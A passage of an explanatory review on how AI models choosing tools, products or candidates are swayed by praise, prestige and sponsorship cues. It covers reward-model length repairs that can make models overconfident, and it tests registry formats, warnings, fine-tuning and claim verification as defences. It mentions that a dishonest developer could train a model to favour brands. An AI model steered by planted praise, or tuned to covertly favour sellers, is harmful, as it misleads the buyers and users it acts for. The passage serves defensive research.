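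Suppose two developers use the same reward model, which has been repaired to penalize length. One developer's language model pads its answers but rarely hedges, so training removes the padding. The other's writes concisely but often hedges, so training removes the hedges and makes it overconfident. The reward model's test scores are the same in both cases.

A second theorem shows that it would be enough for testers to compare answers from a model trained with the original reward and one trained with the repaired reward, measuring both true quality and the other biased features. This result is less surprising, because those measurements define the outcomes. The comparison is hard to do fully, since testers rarely know the true quality of open-ended answers and can check only the biases they have thought of.

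The researchers then reviewed 30 published repairs and found too little reported on any of them to certify success by this standard. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another 12 improved the trained model's answers, but their developers didn't report what happened to the other biases. The developers of the remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the trained model's answers. None of the developers checked whether the trained model had become more confident, although length penalties are likely to have that effect. These findings don't show that the repairs failed, but the developers couldn't rule out a substitution.

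One earlier repair estimated the overall relation between answer length and reward and subtracted it. In a re-test on one set of prompts, this cut the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but that average was misleading. Among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before the repair. The same-prompt result matters more because language model training compares answers to the same prompt.

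The researchers recommend a short training run, or picking the best of many answers, with at least two different reference models. They also want developers to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy. *BiasReducer* includes a prompt that has a language model check an answer for flattery or unjustified agreement, conclusions stated more firmly than the evidence allows, and needless length. These count as problems only when they don't serve the user, so a long answer passes if the question needs one. But the checker is also a language model, so it may have some of the same biases.

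### Taking the praise out

Only a model's developer, or someone with access to its weights, can use most of these repairs. They also reduce bias in choices only if reward models are part of the cause, which remains unsettled. A tool registry can instead change what the choosing model reads, which can work whatever the cause.

Wang tested three formats for the tool descriptions in a registry, using cases in which a praised tool's numeric limit was too low for the task. The original format was continuous prose. The second listed the tool's function, its limit and the praise in separate fields. The third left out the praise.

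| Format | Praise on the unsuitable tool | No praise |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 49% | 84% |
| Separate fields | 75% | 88% |

*How often GPT-5.4-nano picked the tool that could do the job, from Wang.*

Nano picked correctly 49% of the time from prose with praise and 88% of the time from separate fields without praise. Deleting the praise but keeping the prose gave 84%, which is most of the gain. Separate fields help mainly when a registry leaves the sales text in, because they make the praise less harmful.

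Separate fields made no clear difference for GPT-5.4-mini when the praise remained. It picked the capable tool in 89% of cases with prose and praise, 87% with fields and praise, and 100% with fields and no praise. In the sealed subject areas, nano improved from 69% to 94%, and mini made no mistakes in any format.

Some errors remained even without sales text. With separate fields, nano chose correctly only 70% of the time for the 300 MB file, where one limit was in gigabytes. Wang suggests stating limits in the units that tasks use, which would take a registry little effort.

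A shop could similarly give the model a table of prices and specifications, and an employer could give it a standard application form. This would be harder where the text itself is evidence. A reviewer can't judge a paper from a few fields, and a résumé's description of a past job may contain the facts that matter most. Wang's results also come from two small models choosing between two tools.

### Labels and warnings

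A registry could also leave the sales text in place and tell the model that the provider has paid for promotion. Wang tried three such notices in the exploratory experiment with sales-heavy and neutral descriptions: a "Sponsored" label on the sales-heavy tool, a three-star rating for that tool as a "commercial partner", and a general warning in the model's instructions that some tools were commercial partners.

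| Model | Picks of the sales-heavy tool, no notice | "Sponsored" label | Star rating | General warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | −3 | −13 | +1 |
| o4-mini | 99% | −34 | −42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | −29 | −15 | −12 |

*Changes in percentage points, from Wang. The first column is calculated from the published excess over 50%.*

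The label lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models, but four models still chose it more than half the time. The general warning had a clear effect only on Claude. The results cover three subject areas where sales text had worked especially well. When Wang allowed for differences between areas, several of the reductions, including the label's effect on Claude, were no longer clearly different from zero.

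A "Sponsored" label helps a model acting for a buyer by showing that someone is paying to promote an option, but it doesn't show whether the option's description is biased. The label could count against a sponsored tool with an honest description, and it doesn't counter an unsponsored tool's claim to be world-class.

Tang and colleagues had more success with a warning, which they tested on GPT-4o. They told the model to make up its own mind before considering what others think, and to check the facts behind experts' claims. They also told it not to give too much weight to brands and prestige, to pay equal attention to every position in the list, and to ignore irrelevant details.

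| Cue on a weaker option | Accuracy lost without the warning | Accuracy lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper: prestige | 10 | 3.5 |
| Paper: popularity | 8 | 4.5 |
| Candidate: endorsement | 8.5 | 2 |
| Candidate: elite background | 10 | 1 |
| Product: invented top brand | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Product: popularity | 19.5 | 8.5 |

*Percentage points, from Tang and colleagues.*

On average, the warning cut the loss from 10.8 points to 4. It also reduced the harm from direct commands to pick an option. It helped least with popular products, where GPT-4o still lost 8.5 points.

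This warning may have worked better than Wang's for several reasons, the simplest being that it told the model what to do. Wang's warning didn't identify the commercial partners or say how to treat their claims, so a model couldn't use it to tell which tool to avoid. The warning from Tang and colleagues named the kinds of claims the model was about to see. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since they resisted the effects of order and length, which their instructions mentioned, better than those of made-up citations and emotional tone.

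The experiments also offered different choices. Wang's models compared two descriptions of the same tool, so a model that ignored the praise had little else to go on. GPT-4o could still judge by the requirements, because one option met more of them. The experiments also used different models. Researchers could find out which of these differences matters by giving both warnings to the same models on both tasks.

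The benchmark may also make the specific warning look safer than it is. Tang and colleagues attached the claims only to weaker options, so distrusting every such claim could only help. In a real shop, the best seller is sometimes the best product, and a model that ignored true sales figures would sometimes choose a worse one. A company that runs a shopping agent could easily add a warning like this, and a user could include one in a request, but either should test it on cases where the popular option is the best one.

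### Fine-tuning the model that chooses

Tang and colleagues also trained two 14-billion-parameter models to resist the cues. They used 50 recruitment cases, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash that compared the candidates' qualifications and explained why to disregard each cue. They tested the models on 150 other cases.

| Model and cue | Before training: clean → with cue | After training: clean → with cue |
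|---|---|---|
| Qwen, endorsement | 71% → 68% | 78% → 76% |
| Qwen, elite background | 79% → 82% | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen, irrelevant note | 56% → 47% | 67% → 61% |
| DeepSeek, endorsement | 81% → 69% | 82% → 77% |
| DeepSeek, elite background | 79% → 77% | 83% → 83% |
| DeepSeek, irrelevant note | 73% → 60% | 77% → 60% |

*Accuracy, from Tang and colleagues. "DeepSeek" is the model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.*

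The training mostly raised accuracy, but it didn't always make the models more resistant to the biases. Qwen became better at recruitment in general, which largely explains its higher accuracy with an endorsement. DeepSeek lost less accuracy to endorsements than before, but slightly more to irrelevant notes. With 150 test cases, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

An employer with an open model could train it this way at little cost, though nobody has shown that resistance learned from résumés carries over to products. Tang and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use the same method to make a model favor certain brands.

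### Order, verified claims and incentives

A registry can also shuffle its list each time a model reads it. No fixed order is fair to every tool, because some models favor the first place and others the second. Shuffling gives equivalent tools an equal chance over many requests, but place in the list may still decide each single choice. An agent can also ask the model twice, with the order reversed the second time, and look more closely if the answers differ. In Wang's tests of numeric limits, separate fields reduced the effect of order on nano's correct picks from 71 points to 20. If a shop ranks products by quality, shuffling removes useful information.

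None of these measures checks whether a claim is true. Wang points out that structured fields are only as good as their contents, but didn't test ways of checking them. A registry could call a tool to see whether it accepts 500 recipients. A shop could award a best-seller badge from its own sales records and remove health claims that the seller can't document. An employer could confirm a degree with the university. Such checks would let the model keep using the information in claims while removing the reward for inventing them. They seem the most promising answer to false evidence, but they are the most expensive and least tested.

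Sellers are unlikely to give up praise by themselves, because they face the dilemma described earlier. Wang calculates how much praise could cost before it stopped paying in a registry with two equivalent tools. Let κ be the factor by which praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection. If both providers use praise, each gets half the requests. A provider that stops gets only 1/(κ + 1) of them. Using praise therefore pays as long as its cost, as a share of the income from half the requests, is less than:

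(κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

The limit is 0.92 for nano (κ ≈ 23) and 0.82 for mini (κ ≈ 10), so a provider would keep writing praise even if doing so cost most of the income from its fair share of requests. If the registry removed the sales text and shuffled the list, praise would bring no extra requests, and providers would have no reason to pay for it.

The platform must also want to remove sales text. In Affonso's simulated market, the platform profited by selling the best positions, and buyers did worse. A shop that earns money from promoted listings may have little reason to make promotion ineffective. A company whose agent shops across many stores has more reason to remove sales text before its model reads a page, but it lacks the stores' sales records and may be unable to check sellers' claims.
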